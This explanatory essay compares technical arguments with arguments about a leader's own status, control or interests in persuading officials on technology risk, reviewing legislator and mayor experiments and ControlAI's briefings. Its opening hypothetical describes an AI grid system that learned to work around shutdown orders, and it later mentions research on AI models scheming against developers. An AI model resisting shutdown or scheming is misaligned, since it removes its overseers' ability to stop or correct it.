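# How technical arguments and arguments about status, control and interests persuade leaders on technology risk

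## What are the two kinds of argument, and how can their effects be told apart?

People who warn that a technology is dangerous usually cannot do much about it themselves. They have to persuade a decision-maker, meaning someone whose office or wealth lets them shape policy on that technology, such as a head of government, legislator, senior official or company head. Physicists faced this problem with the atomic bomb and chemists with the ozone layer, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers face it now. Advocates can present evidence of the danger, or they can explain how it would affect the decision-maker's own position. They disagree about which works better, and few researchers have directly compared the effects of the two approaches on people in power.

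Suppose a company wants a licence to let a new AI system run a country's electricity grid. The prime minister has to decide, and an adviser thinks the system might not obey an order to shut down.

The adviser could give a mechanism and a probability. The developers rewarded the system in training for keeping the supply steady. A shutdown interrupts the supply, so the system may have learned to work around shutdowns. It worked around them in 4 of 200 trials, and the adviser puts the chance of a serious blackout in the first year at about 2 percent.

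Or the adviser could talk about control: once this thing runs the grid, prime minister, you will not be able to switch it off.

A third version is about status. The adviser tells the prime minister, "You will be remembered as the leader who gave a machine control of the grid or, if you insist on a proper off switch, as the one whose rule other countries copied." The adviser could also talk about votes and money, and say that a blackout in January would lose the prime minister the next election and that the factory owners who fund the party's campaigns would stop paying.

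The version with the probability uses analytic framing, which presents a risk through evidence, causal mechanisms, probabilities and costs. The versions about control, standing, and votes and money use status-based framing, which presents a risk through its effect on the listener's own standing, control or interests. Either kind of framing can include losses. Saying that a blackout would cost the country two billion is analytic, while saying that it would lose the prime minister a parliamentary majority is status-based.

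Status-based framing always appeals to the listener's status. The speaker's standing is a separate matter, messenger authority, and the two are easy to confuse. A Nobel laureate who delivers a warning has more messenger authority because of the prize, whereas an adviser who suggests that the prime minister might win a Nobel prize by acting is using status-based framing. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, likewise treats speakers and receivers as separate elements of persuasion. A researcher who has a general deliver the warning about control and a graduate student deliver the one about probability will learn little about either framing, because the messenger could explain any difference in effect.

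### How an argument can shift a judgement

Druckman uses a simple model of attitudes that helps here. A person's attitude to something is a weighted sum, A = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …, where each v is how good or bad the thing looks on one consideration and each w is how much that consideration matters to the person at the time. The weights add up to 1. An argument can change a score, or it can change the weights. Here are some made-up numbers for the prime minister's attitude to the licence:

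| Consideration | Score | Weight at first | Weight after the argument about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | +6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Risk of a blackout | −2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Own control over the grid | −8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Attitude to the licence | | +2.2 | −1.2 |

At first the prime minister favours the licence. If the analytic argument succeeds completely, the score for blackout risk drops from −2 to −8. With the original weights, the prime minister's attitude falls to +0.4, which is still in favour. The argument about control changes only what the prime minister is thinking about, not the scores, but it lowers the attitude to −1.2, which is against the licence.

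The status-based framing appears to have worked, but it also reduced the weight on the blackout risk from 0.3 to 0.2, because the weights must add up to 1. Suppose the company now offers the prime minister a personal say over which cities get power first in a shortage. The score for control rises from −8 to +5, and the attitude becomes +4.0. The prime minister now likes the licence more than before anyone gave a warning, even though the system is just as dangerous as before.

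The numbers could have come out the other way. The two framings differ in subject matter, and each is only loosely tied to a mechanism. For example, a vivid account of how the system evades shutdown might raise the weight on blackouts as well as the score.

This also means that the adviser's four versions differ in content as well as wording. *Framing Theory* distinguishes equivalency frames, which phrase logically identical content differently, from emphasis frames, which raise different considerations that may all be relevant. "It shut down properly in 98 percent of trials" and "it failed to in 2 percent" are equivalency frames. The adviser's four warnings are emphasis frames. So if the warning about votes works best, that may be because arguments about votes persuade prime ministers, or just because this adviser had a strong case about votes and a weak one about the machine.

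### Real appeals mix the two

Outside experiments, hardly anyone uses only one kind of argument. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI development (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). Mentioning the prize appealed to their status, but Altman wanted them to agree on technical matters, namely shared standards and testing. Pareesa Afreen, in The News International's *Altman* (2026), compared the proposal to a shared checklist rather than a sweeping treaty.

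*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) called this an attempt to appeal to the leaders' egos. The Lowy Institute's commentary *Trump’s Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net*, published the same week, was more hopeful, on the grounds that the prospect of the medal had already influenced Trump's decisions. But even if the two presidents had signed something the next day, nobody could have told from the signature whether the medal or the checklist had persuaded them.

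Claims about control are even harder to classify, because they can also be technical claims. AI researchers use "loss of control" for a situation in which nobody, including the makers and the state, can direct or stop an AI system. Whether a given system could cause this depends on how it works, and engineers can partly test for it. The adviser's claim that "you will not be able to switch it off" is both a prediction about a machine and a statement about the prime minister's power.

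A rough test is whether the argument would still work if the prime minister resigned tomorrow. It is mostly analytic if the adviser could make it equally well to the successor or to a room of engineers, and mostly status-based if it depends on this particular prime minister's wish to stay in charge. The test also picks out a similar-sounding but quite different claim, that the company's chief executive will control the grid instead of the prime minister. In that case the machine works perfectly, but the listener thinks the wrong person controls it and may well respond by trying to take control of it.

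### Attention, belief, public position and action

The adviser's warning could have "worked" in at least four ways. It may have got the prime minister's attention, leading to a reading of the note or a meeting. It may have changed the prime minister's belief about how dangerous the system is, which researchers call updating when new information causes the change. The prime minister may take a public position in a speech or signed statement, or may act by refusing the licence.

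Each of these can happen without the next. People read things out of curiosity, or in order to rebut them. Whether someone who has read the note believes it depends a good deal on source credibility and motivated reasoning. Source credibility is how far a listener thinks a speaker is both competent and honest on the matter. It differs from messenger authority because a famous scientist can have high standing and still strike the prime minister as a partisan, and an adviser can lose credibility through the choice of argument itself. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that this has limits, because people reach the conclusions they want only as far as they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

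Druckman cautions that when a warning fails to persuade, the listener may have wanted an accurate answer and found the message unconvincing, so the failure alone does not show motivated reasoning. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to measure the listener's motive or change it.

Leaders' and diplomats' public positions can also differ from their beliefs for more ordinary reasons. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021) point out in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* that leaders need the support of the groups that keep them in power, and that ambassadors bargain within instructions from their capitals. An ambassador can come to believe a warning and still vote against it. Sometimes a leader repeats an ally's warning without believing it. Forlini reported that Trump and Xi had both rejected an AI slowdown ahead of their meeting. This is weak evidence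 of what either man believed, because it was a public position and concerned a slowdown, which is not quite what Altman had proposed.

According to Druckman, whether people act on an attitude depends on how firmly they hold it, what others around them do and approve of, their emotions, and whether they think they are able to act. The same argument can even push attitude and action in opposite directions. For example, talk of a loss may make people want to prevent it but also remind them how little time or money they have to spare.

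Two arguments can rank differently depending on whether a researcher counts readers or decisions. Suppose that 40 in 100 ministers read a note about their standing and 20 in 100 read a note about probabilities. If 10% of those who read the first note go on to act, and 30% of those who read the second do, then 4 in 100 ministers act after reading the first and 6 in 100 after reading the second. A researcher who counted only readers would recommend the note about standing, even though more ministers acted after reading the note about probabilities.

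### What experiments and historical cases can show

Comparing the arguments leaders heard with what they did next is not a reliable way to measure the arguments' effects, because advisers choose arguments to suit the leader. For example, an adviser will bring graphs to a prime minister who likes them. Druckman et al. warn in *Experiments* that people who look alike in everything researchers have observed may still differ in unmeasured ways, including how open they are to persuasion. Random assignment deals with this. If a coin toss decides who gets which version, the two groups will differ only by chance before they read anything, and with enough people those differences become small.

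A field experiment is a randomised test on people doing their real work, who usually do not know that they are in a study. Researchers might send two versions of a genuine briefing on the grid system to 400 legislators' offices, then count the replies and requests for meetings. Field experiments measure real behaviour, but mostly behaviour that is easy to count, so they are strongest on attention. No one can hand out grid licences at random. Some researchers object to running such tests on officials without their knowledge, because it involves deception. *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2021) reports this objection from several of the specialists consulted.

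In a survey experiment, researchers again assign people at random to read different versions of a text, then ask them questions. This method is better for measuring beliefs and for isolating the effect of a single sentence. However, the scenario is usually hypothetical, so a prime minister responding to it doesn't face the pressure from donors that a real decision can bring. Dietrich and colleagues note that presidents and prime ministers are often out of reach, so advisers, diplomats or senior officers stand in for them. Vis and Stolwijk found response rates from 10 to 90 percent in earlier studies. A low rate doesn't bias the results if those who answer resemble those who do not, but officials who like weighing evidence may also be more likely to fill in questionnaires.

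Samples are also small. If 120 legislators are split among four versions of a warning, only 30 read each one. Suppose 15 of 30 support a delay after reading one version and 21 of 30 after reading another. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large (50 percent against 70) more than one time in ten. Testing each version with two messengers instead of one would reduce each group to 15.

Officials also delegate to their staff. Some of the specialists whom Vis and Stolwijk consulted worried that staff fill in online surveys meant for politicians, and the suggested remedy is to ask at the end who answered. Staff opinions are useful because legislative staff link members of Congress to their constituents (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2022, *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*), but they are not the politician's own. Delegation could also distort a comparison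 of framings. Vis and Stolwijk pass on the advice to keep the explanation of a study simple, because politicians may hand a detailed one to a staff specialist. A minister might likewise hand over a long technical warning but personally read a short one about the next election. Any difference in response could then come from the readers rather than the arguments.

Officials may also agree out of politeness, since Dietrich and colleagues describe them as under pressure to present themselves and their institutions in a good light. This politeness cancels out when researchers compare the groups, unless one version of the argument invites more of it. The technical version may do so, because "I was persuaded by the evidence" is much more respectable to say than "I was worried about my job". Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. Half of the officials see four harmless statements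 and report only *how many* they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would oppose this system mainly because it weakens my office". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has had to admit it.

Historical cases are the main source of evidence on what persuades leaders to act, because only they involve real leaders making high-stakes decisions. The causes of a decision are also hardest to separate in these cases. Leaders' memoirs are a poor guide to what persuaded them, because leaders write them knowing how things turned out and wanting to protect their reputations. They will tend to recall careful study of the evidence, where an aide might recall political pressure such as a bad poll. Papers that officials wrote before they knew the outcome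 deserve more trust, although officials also write minutes with their readers in mind.

An argument is also rarely the only thing that could have changed a leader's mind. Suppose the adviser warns the prime minister on Monday about being remembered for a disaster, a neighbouring country has a blackout on Wednesday, and the prime minister suspends the licence on Friday. The adviser will credit the warning. A historian could check whether officials had begun drafting the suspension before the blackout, or whether leaders elsewhere who saw the same blackout but had no such adviser also suspended their licences. If those leaders did, the blackout was probably enough.

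## What gets a busy legislator to pay attention to a technology risk?

Many warnings fail before anyone weighs them, because nobody in the office opens them. In the summer of 2020 the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a group that passes research on to lawmakers, sent five emails summarising pandemic research to about 3,000 US state legislators. All of them worked on health or family issues. Even so, 46 percent never opened any of the five, and only 19 percent always opened them quickly, according to COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?*

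There are more than 7,000 state legislators, and most get their information by email. This makes them hard to reach but well suited to field experiments.

### Six emails about AI

In late 2021 two political scientists did this with AI. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email offered some material on AI and an invitation to a webinar for state legislators that December. There were six versions, made by crossing three kinds of content with two frames:

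| Content | Competition frame | Ethics frame |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | A story, such as the growing rivalry between the US and China | A story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error |
| Expert information | Facts and a fact sheet on economic and geopolitical effects | Facts and a fact sheet on social and ethical effects |
| Background (the control) | A description of the think tank and a link to its website | The same description and link |

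The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control, and narratives raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control's plain description (a made-up figure), about 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the narrative. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, which surprised them because people who work on AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise.

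The frames made no difference either. Schiff and Schiff explain in their own account of the study that legislators of both parties were just as interested in the ethics emails as in the competition emails, although advocates often assume that American politicians will listen to talk of China and ignore talk of rights. The competition frame is close to race framing, which presents a technology as a contest that one's own side must win against a rival.

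That result may be out of date. AI was a new subject for most state legislatures in 2021, and neither party was closely identified with it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a 2026 study that surveyed 129 state legislators and followed AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, describes early years in which compromise was common and lawmakers deferred to non-partisan experts. Partisanship has grown since, so some Republicans might now see an email about AI ethics as Democratic messaging.

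Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI also engaged more, which suggests that newcomers want help. So did offices in better-resourced legislatures. Some US legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have full-time staff, and the legislatures that most need outside information about AI probably have the least time and staff to read it.

The experiment doesn't compare analytic framing with status-based framing, although people could easily cite it as if it did. A story and a fact sheet differ in form, but both can give evidence about a technology. The arrest of Robert Williams is evidence about facial recognition from a single case. The competition frame is closer to an argument about interests, but the interests are the country's. It would work as well on the legislator's successor, so it is mostly analytic by the resignation test in the previous section. None of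 the six emails was designed around the legislator's own seat, powers or reputation.

### Why a click is not persuasion

A click shows only that someone paid attention, and that person may have been an intern rather than the legislator. Someone who opened the story about Williams may have finished it thinking the police had made an understandable mistake, and some webinar attendees were presumably already worried about AI.

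Interest can also disappear between one step and the next, as an experiment on a different subject shows. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed state legislators in March and April 2021 about adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse and neglect, which raise the risk of mental illness and addiction later in life. One version gave national figures. Another gave figures for the legislator's own state. The third gave the state figures and added what child maltreatment costs the state in child welfare, special education and criminal justice. Each email linked to a one-page brief and offered a conversation with the researcher. The first round reached 6,509 legislators:

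| Version | Opened the email | Clicked through to the brief | Asked for a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| State figures only | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| National figures only | 18.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

Legislators opened the version with costs clearly more often than the other two, but click rates were nearly the same for all three, and only 16 legislators in the whole country asked to talk. Purtle and colleagues attribute the extra opens to the subject line, which mentioned economic impact and is all that a person sees before opening. The researchers also searched legislators' social media posts and newsletters from the next two months. Only 3.9 percent of legislators mentioned the issue, and the version they had received made no clear difference.

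Even the result on opens is less certain than it looks. To stop colleagues from comparing emails, the researchers assigned whole states to a version, so in one sense they had 50 participants rather than 6,509. Legislators in the same state tend to behave alike, sometimes for technical reasons. For example, the researchers recorded an open when an invisible image in the email downloaded, and some email servers block such images. Allowing for these similarities hardly changed the estimated advantage of the version with costs over the one with national figures, but it made the estimate much less certain. The odds of opening the version with costs could have been anywhere from about half to 2.7 times the odds of opening the other.

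Democrats opened the version with costs more often than the version with national figures (28.4 percent against 19.3 percent), while Republicans opened the two at about the same rate (17.4 and 17.8 percent). Yet in earlier surveys, Republican legislators had put more value on economic evidence than Democrats had. State figures were also expected to appeal to Republicans, but only 11.3 percent of them opened the email that offered state figures alone. If these differences are real, asking legislators what kind of argument they want is a poor way to find out what they will read.

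Emphasizing costs to the state budget is still analytic framing, so this experiment doesn't test status-based framing either. It does show that advice about subject lines depends on what is measured, since the data on opens support mentioning budget costs but the data on clicks don't support any recommendation.

### Forty-five minutes with a parliamentarian

A meeting gives an advocate far more of a politician's attention than an email. Between late 2024 and May 2025, a policy adviser at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), met and briefed, usually alongside a colleague, more than 70 British parliamentarians. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

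*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), an adviser's account, reports that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT occasionally, perhaps for help with a speech. One staff member thought it was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One parliamentarian said that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it.

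Their offices could do little to fill the gap. Members of the Commons typically had three to five staff, many of whom spent their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures had two to four, and some peers had none. Hardly anyone had time to research AI, which may be why cold emails worked better than the adviser expected. These politicians couldn't get a free 45-minute briefing with room for "silly questions" from their own staff. Persistence also helped, since a reply often depended on whose message was at the top of the inbox that day.

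The briefers opened with a list of names rather than a mechanism or a probability. The list came from a 2023 statement, signed by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The adviser would hand over the list and watch the parliamentarian read it, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates was there. An unknown campaigner who says that AI could kill everyone has to prove it on the spot, and leticiagarcia admits to lacking the authority to do that alone. The signatories' authority made parliamentarians patient enough to listen to the technical explanation that followed.

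Some parliamentarians objected that company heads talk up the danger to attract investment. Citing more prestigious sources does not resolve this doubt about credibility. The briefers instead pointed to people who had made sacrifices to speak out, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to talk about the risks, and employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares.

The rest of the briefing included an Apollo Research experiment on AI models that scheme against their developers' intentions, and a comparison with bridges and medicines, whose makers must first show that they are safe. It also cited a YouGov poll in which 79 percent of Britons wanted an AI regulator. The poll comes close to status-based framing because it shows elected politicians what their own voters think. Too much technical detail seemed to do harm. Parliamentarians who take a public position have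 to defend it to constituents and colleagues, so even a convincing argument is no use if nobody can repeat it a week later. The briefers therefore relied on short lines such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line.

ControlAI judged its meetings with British politicians by what they did afterwards, because they rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. One in three agreed to support its campaign publicly, although people had told the organisation at the start that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

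### How much the signatures show

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's supporters in British legislatures had grown to 125, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which puts the success rate at 48.5 percent. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the organisation's own account, likewise reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign.

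The 48.5 percent rate covers only politicians who were not supporters before their meeting and leaves out those who signed by email or before the meeting began. If each of 160 meetings had involved one such politician, that rate would give about 78 signatures. So quite a few of the 125 probably signed without a briefing to persuade them. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents brought in five to ten signatures.

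The briefings may have improved, but the rise from a third to a half doesn't show that they did. AI also became more capable and more prominent in the news over those months, and it is easier for legislators to add their names to a list when many others already have.

Selection is the larger problem. ControlAI first wrote to all British lawmakers, then mostly briefed those who accepted. Politicians who give a stranger 45 minutes to warn them about AI are probably more curious or more worried than their colleagues, and some would have signed after reading a single page. The fact that half signed is therefore weak evidence of how a briefing would affect the politicians who ignored the emails.

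There was no comparison group either. lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, such as the People's Pledge, which signed up 87 members of the Commons in about a year for a referendum on the European Union. ControlAI's pace of about 94 parliamentarians a year compares well with that. But all eight campaigns were well known and fairly successful, and they asked for very different things, from a vague affiliation to support for a specific bill. lgonza and the co-authors declare a conflict of interest, because they belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded. The comparison covers only speed, so it can't show how many of the politicians who backed ControlAI would have supported regulation anyway, or which part of the briefing mattered.

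ControlAI could have learned something about the second question with little extra effort. The briefers could have tossed a coin before each of 160 meetings to decide whether to open with the list of names or with the evidence about how AI systems behave. With about 80 meetings of each kind and about half of the politicians signing, a gap in signing rates of around 16 percentage points would have been hard to put down to chance. Instead, they kept about 80 percent of the pitch fixed, varied the rest, and watched for signs of interest, such as a politician writing something down. This is a sensible way to improve a pitch, but signs of interest are again a measure of attention.

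It is also hard to tell what a signature means, since any sentence in the statement could be a parliamentarian's reason for signing. The statement begins by reporting that laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation, while more specialised AI boosts growth.

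Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, is leading ControlAI's push for official recognition of AI as a security threat. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), she gives at least two reasons, which are existential risk and the concern that Britain depends completely on American and Chinese models and is being left behind. She wants heavy investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence. Her support for the campaign therefore rests on concern about both the technology's danger and the country's standing.

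Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026 a cross-party group tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the Commons, later introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted against the development of superintelligence. Bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). By September there were bills with the same aim in Britain and the United States (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The legislators who took these steps do not control the government's programme.

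From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. Still, the gap suggests that a minister's attention is much scarcer than a backbencher's, and that success with one may not carry over to the other.

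Advocates in the United States, working the equivalent of roughly one full-time job, briefed 18 members of Congress as well as staff in more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. These figures count meetings, not supporters, but they show that advocates in Washington usually meet with staff rather than members.

### What an adviser inside Congress saw

Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) describes Congress as "hungry for technical expertise". The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which places scientists in congressional offices, had 36 fellows for about 90 openings. Wagstaff recommends that scientists outside Congress write a single page and, if possible, deliver it in person.

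That hunger favors analytic framing, but it doesn't guarantee action. In the autumn of 2023 the Senate held nine forums on AI, each with more than 20 experts, compared with about three witnesses at an ordinary hearing. Wagstaff's summary of that Congress lists laws on AI for aerial refuelling and airport efficiency, but no regulation of AI.

Wagstaff also looked for a Republican senator to co-lead a bill on teaching consumers about AI. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) lists some of the replies: Kelly was not on the right committee, the office was focusing on a different AI topic, and could the bill cost nothing? These objections were about jurisdiction, time and money, not whether people misunderstand AI, so better evidence of the problem would not have removed them. Mike Rounds, a Republican, eventually joined, and a merged version of the bill came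 back in 2025 with no funds attached.

A project description from Rutgers (2024) argues that go-betweens within government may have the most influence, because they have relationships with policymakers and see them routinely. It gives the example of state legislators with scientific training, whom colleagues treat as trusted sources. Legislators might therefore trust a briefing from such a colleague more than the same briefing from ControlAI.

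### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment on officials appears to have directly compared a technical argument about a risk with an argument about the official's own power or status. Such a test would not be hard to run on state legislators. In December 2025 an executive order told the federal government to evaluate and challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so a status-based email could truthfully tell legislators that Washington wants to take decisions about AI away from them. A technical email could describe how often a particular kind of AI system fails. Both would need the same sender, length and invitation. If 3 percent of offices clicked on one version, as in the study by Purtle and colleagues, randomly splitting 7,300 offices between the two emails would be enough to detect a click rate of a little over 4 percent for the other.

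## Do officials change their minds when shown evidence?

The best evidence that analytic framing can influence people in power comes from Brazil. Brazilian mayors are reasonable stand-ins for national leaders because voters elect them directly and they have wide powers over local schools, health care and taxes. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. One measured how far research changed officials' beliefs, and the other whether it changed what their governments did.

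### What Brazilian mayors paid for, believed and did

In 2017 and 2018, Hjort and colleagues recruited 764 officials, about half of them mayors, during breaks at municipal conferences. Each official guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The average guess was 0.42 standard deviations, about twice what a year of high school adds in Brazil. Each official then received 100 tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and could give some up to see the result of a study of such a programme.

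The officials offered 45 tickets on average, worth about $36 by the researchers' estimate, and 99 percent offered something. They offered about 9 percent more for large studies than for small ones. These offers are a better sign of interest than survey answers because the officials were willing to give up part of their chance at a holiday.

A random draw then set the price, usually at zero, so most officials saw a result regardless of what they had offered. After seeing their first study, officials moved their guesses an average of a little over a third of the way toward its result. Those whose guesses were further from the result moved them further, roughly in proportion. Two small studies with large effects raised the average guess to about 0.5, while a large American study lowered it to 0.35. On average, officials took disappointing results as seriously as encouraging ones.

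Individual officials varied a lot. About 28 percent did not change their guess, 15 percent moved away from the result and 13 percent overshot it. Some of this variation is an artefact of the tablet, which accepted answers only in steps of 0.1. An official whose real belief went from 0.46 to 0.54 would have entered 0.5 both times. The researchers asked for the new guess within minutes, so they can't tell whether the change lasted.

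Their experiment on taxes followed officials for much longer. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors about to start a new term attended a national convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A presenter described trials in which simple reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes, and handed out a short brief. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.

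Between 15 and 24 months later, callers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. Attending the session had raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by about 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities used them. The estimate was nearly the same when based on answers from tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to flatter the researchers. Mayors and tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work.

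This is rare evidence of action by heads of government, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. The estimate also applies only to mayors who attended. Most of those invited did not, so the invitation itself raised use of the letters by only about 4 points.

It also isn't clear that the evidence persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation to send letters might have had the same effect. The control group heard no argument for the letters, so the experiment can't show whether evidence works better than status-based framing. The letters also gave mayors a way to get something nearly all of them already wanted. They brought in money during a fiscal crisis, cost little and annoyed few people.

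### Evidence that one's own party would rather not hear

In a national survey experiment, Lee (2021, *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*) found that American local and state policy makers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards expert evidence whether or not it suited their party. Lee presented established findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some findings would be awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. The article cites work on rent control, genetically engineered crops and the risk of HIV from injecting drugs. Lee compared officials who saw the findings with officials who did not, and compared the same officials before and after seeing them.

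In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues checked the analysis and found it "nearly perfectly replicable". This suggests the calculations are sound, but it doesn't show that other officials would respond in the same way. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment with local officials across the United States, in which strong evidence again shifted attitudes.

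Officials can move towards the evidence without accepting it. Suppose the evidence shows an effect of 10, and two officials start with guesses of 8 and 0. If each moves about a third of the way to 10, as the Brazilian officials did, they end up at about 8.7 and 3.3. The second official has moved more, but is still far from the evidence and may well vote as before. Lee's respondents also didn't have to defend their answers to a party leader or a donor. In other experiments, politicians have misread figures that contradicted their views.

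Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested whether research briefings affect a more public act, cosponsoring a bill, which means publicly adding one's name to it. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending bills. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes holding the briefings with about 75 legislators in a Southern state on behalf of a caucus (a group of legislators with a shared interest). Nearly 10 percent of legislators cosponsored the average bill on veterans' affairs, and the briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points.

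The real effect may have been larger, because legislators copy each other. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argues that many of their positions are linked, so changing one mind can change others. If a briefed legislator persuaded an unbriefed colleague, both would have signed, and comparing them would show no effect. For someone with a warning to deliver, persuading one well-chosen legislator may therefore achieve as much as several meetings.

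### The same facts from a lobbyist

Zelizer and two colleagues later obtained much less encouraging results. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four field experiments between 2016 and 2018, three of them in a Northern state and one in the same Southern legislature as the earlier briefings. Real lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about real bills and budget items. In the Southern state, a legislative staffer also gave the same information to other legislators. The researchers counted cosponsorships in the South and supportive tweets in the North:

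| Place and year | Who gave the information | Public support with the information | Public support without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Veterans' advocate, in person | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| South, 2016 | Legislative staffer, in person | 26.7% | 16.3% |
| North, 2016 | College lobbyist, by email | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| North, 2017 | College lobbyist, by email and post | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| North, 2018 | Head of a trade association, by email | 0% | 0% |

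None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust a non-partisan staffer more than someone promoting a cause, which would make source credibility the deciding factor. The advocate already had ties to the legislature, having interned there and regularly attended the veterans' caucus, and met 22 of the 24 assigned legislators in person.

But the staffer's success is less impressive than it looks in the table because, by chance, the staffer's briefings covered two especially popular bills more often than expected. After the researchers adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell to 4 points, with a plausible range from about −2 to +10. The adjusted gap between the staffer and the advocate, about 5 points, could also be due to chance. Zelizer's earlier experiment gives the credibility explanation some support, since the same kind of briefing raised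 cosponsorship by a similar amount, but that experiment did not include a lobbyist.

The experiments in the North are described as lobbying, but they also bear directly on analytic framing. In 2016 and 2017 the college lobbyist asked every legislator in the study to tweet in support of two budget items, student aid and building grants. For one of the two items, chosen at random, each legislator also received a page of research on its history, costs and benefits. The experiments therefore compared a request backed by evidence with a bare request, which the Brazilian tax experiment did not do. Adding the evidence made no detectable difference. An increase of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely for 2016, as is one of more than about 2.5 points for 2017.

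Some legislators or their staff may never have read the page. Tweeting is also an odd thing for a lobbyist to ask for, and legislators can support a proposal without saying so publicly. One replied, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." Other differences from Brazil probably matter as much. The page carried the logo of a college that stood to gain from the money, while a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session on tax letters. The lobbyists reached legislators late, when the bills were largely written, while the mayors heard about the letters just before a four-year term. A mayor can also tell the tax office to send letters, whereas a convinced legislator is one vote among many.

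Personal contact may persuade officials when a page of facts doesn't. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by meeting the staff in the capitol building.

### How officials weigh good news, bad news and margins of error

Officials can take evidence seriously and still misjudge how much it should change their minds. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied this with 400 people, recruited mainly through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 percent were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or worked for aid agencies. The policymakers were more optimistic than the researchers about how well development programmes would work. They were also surer of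 their estimates, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

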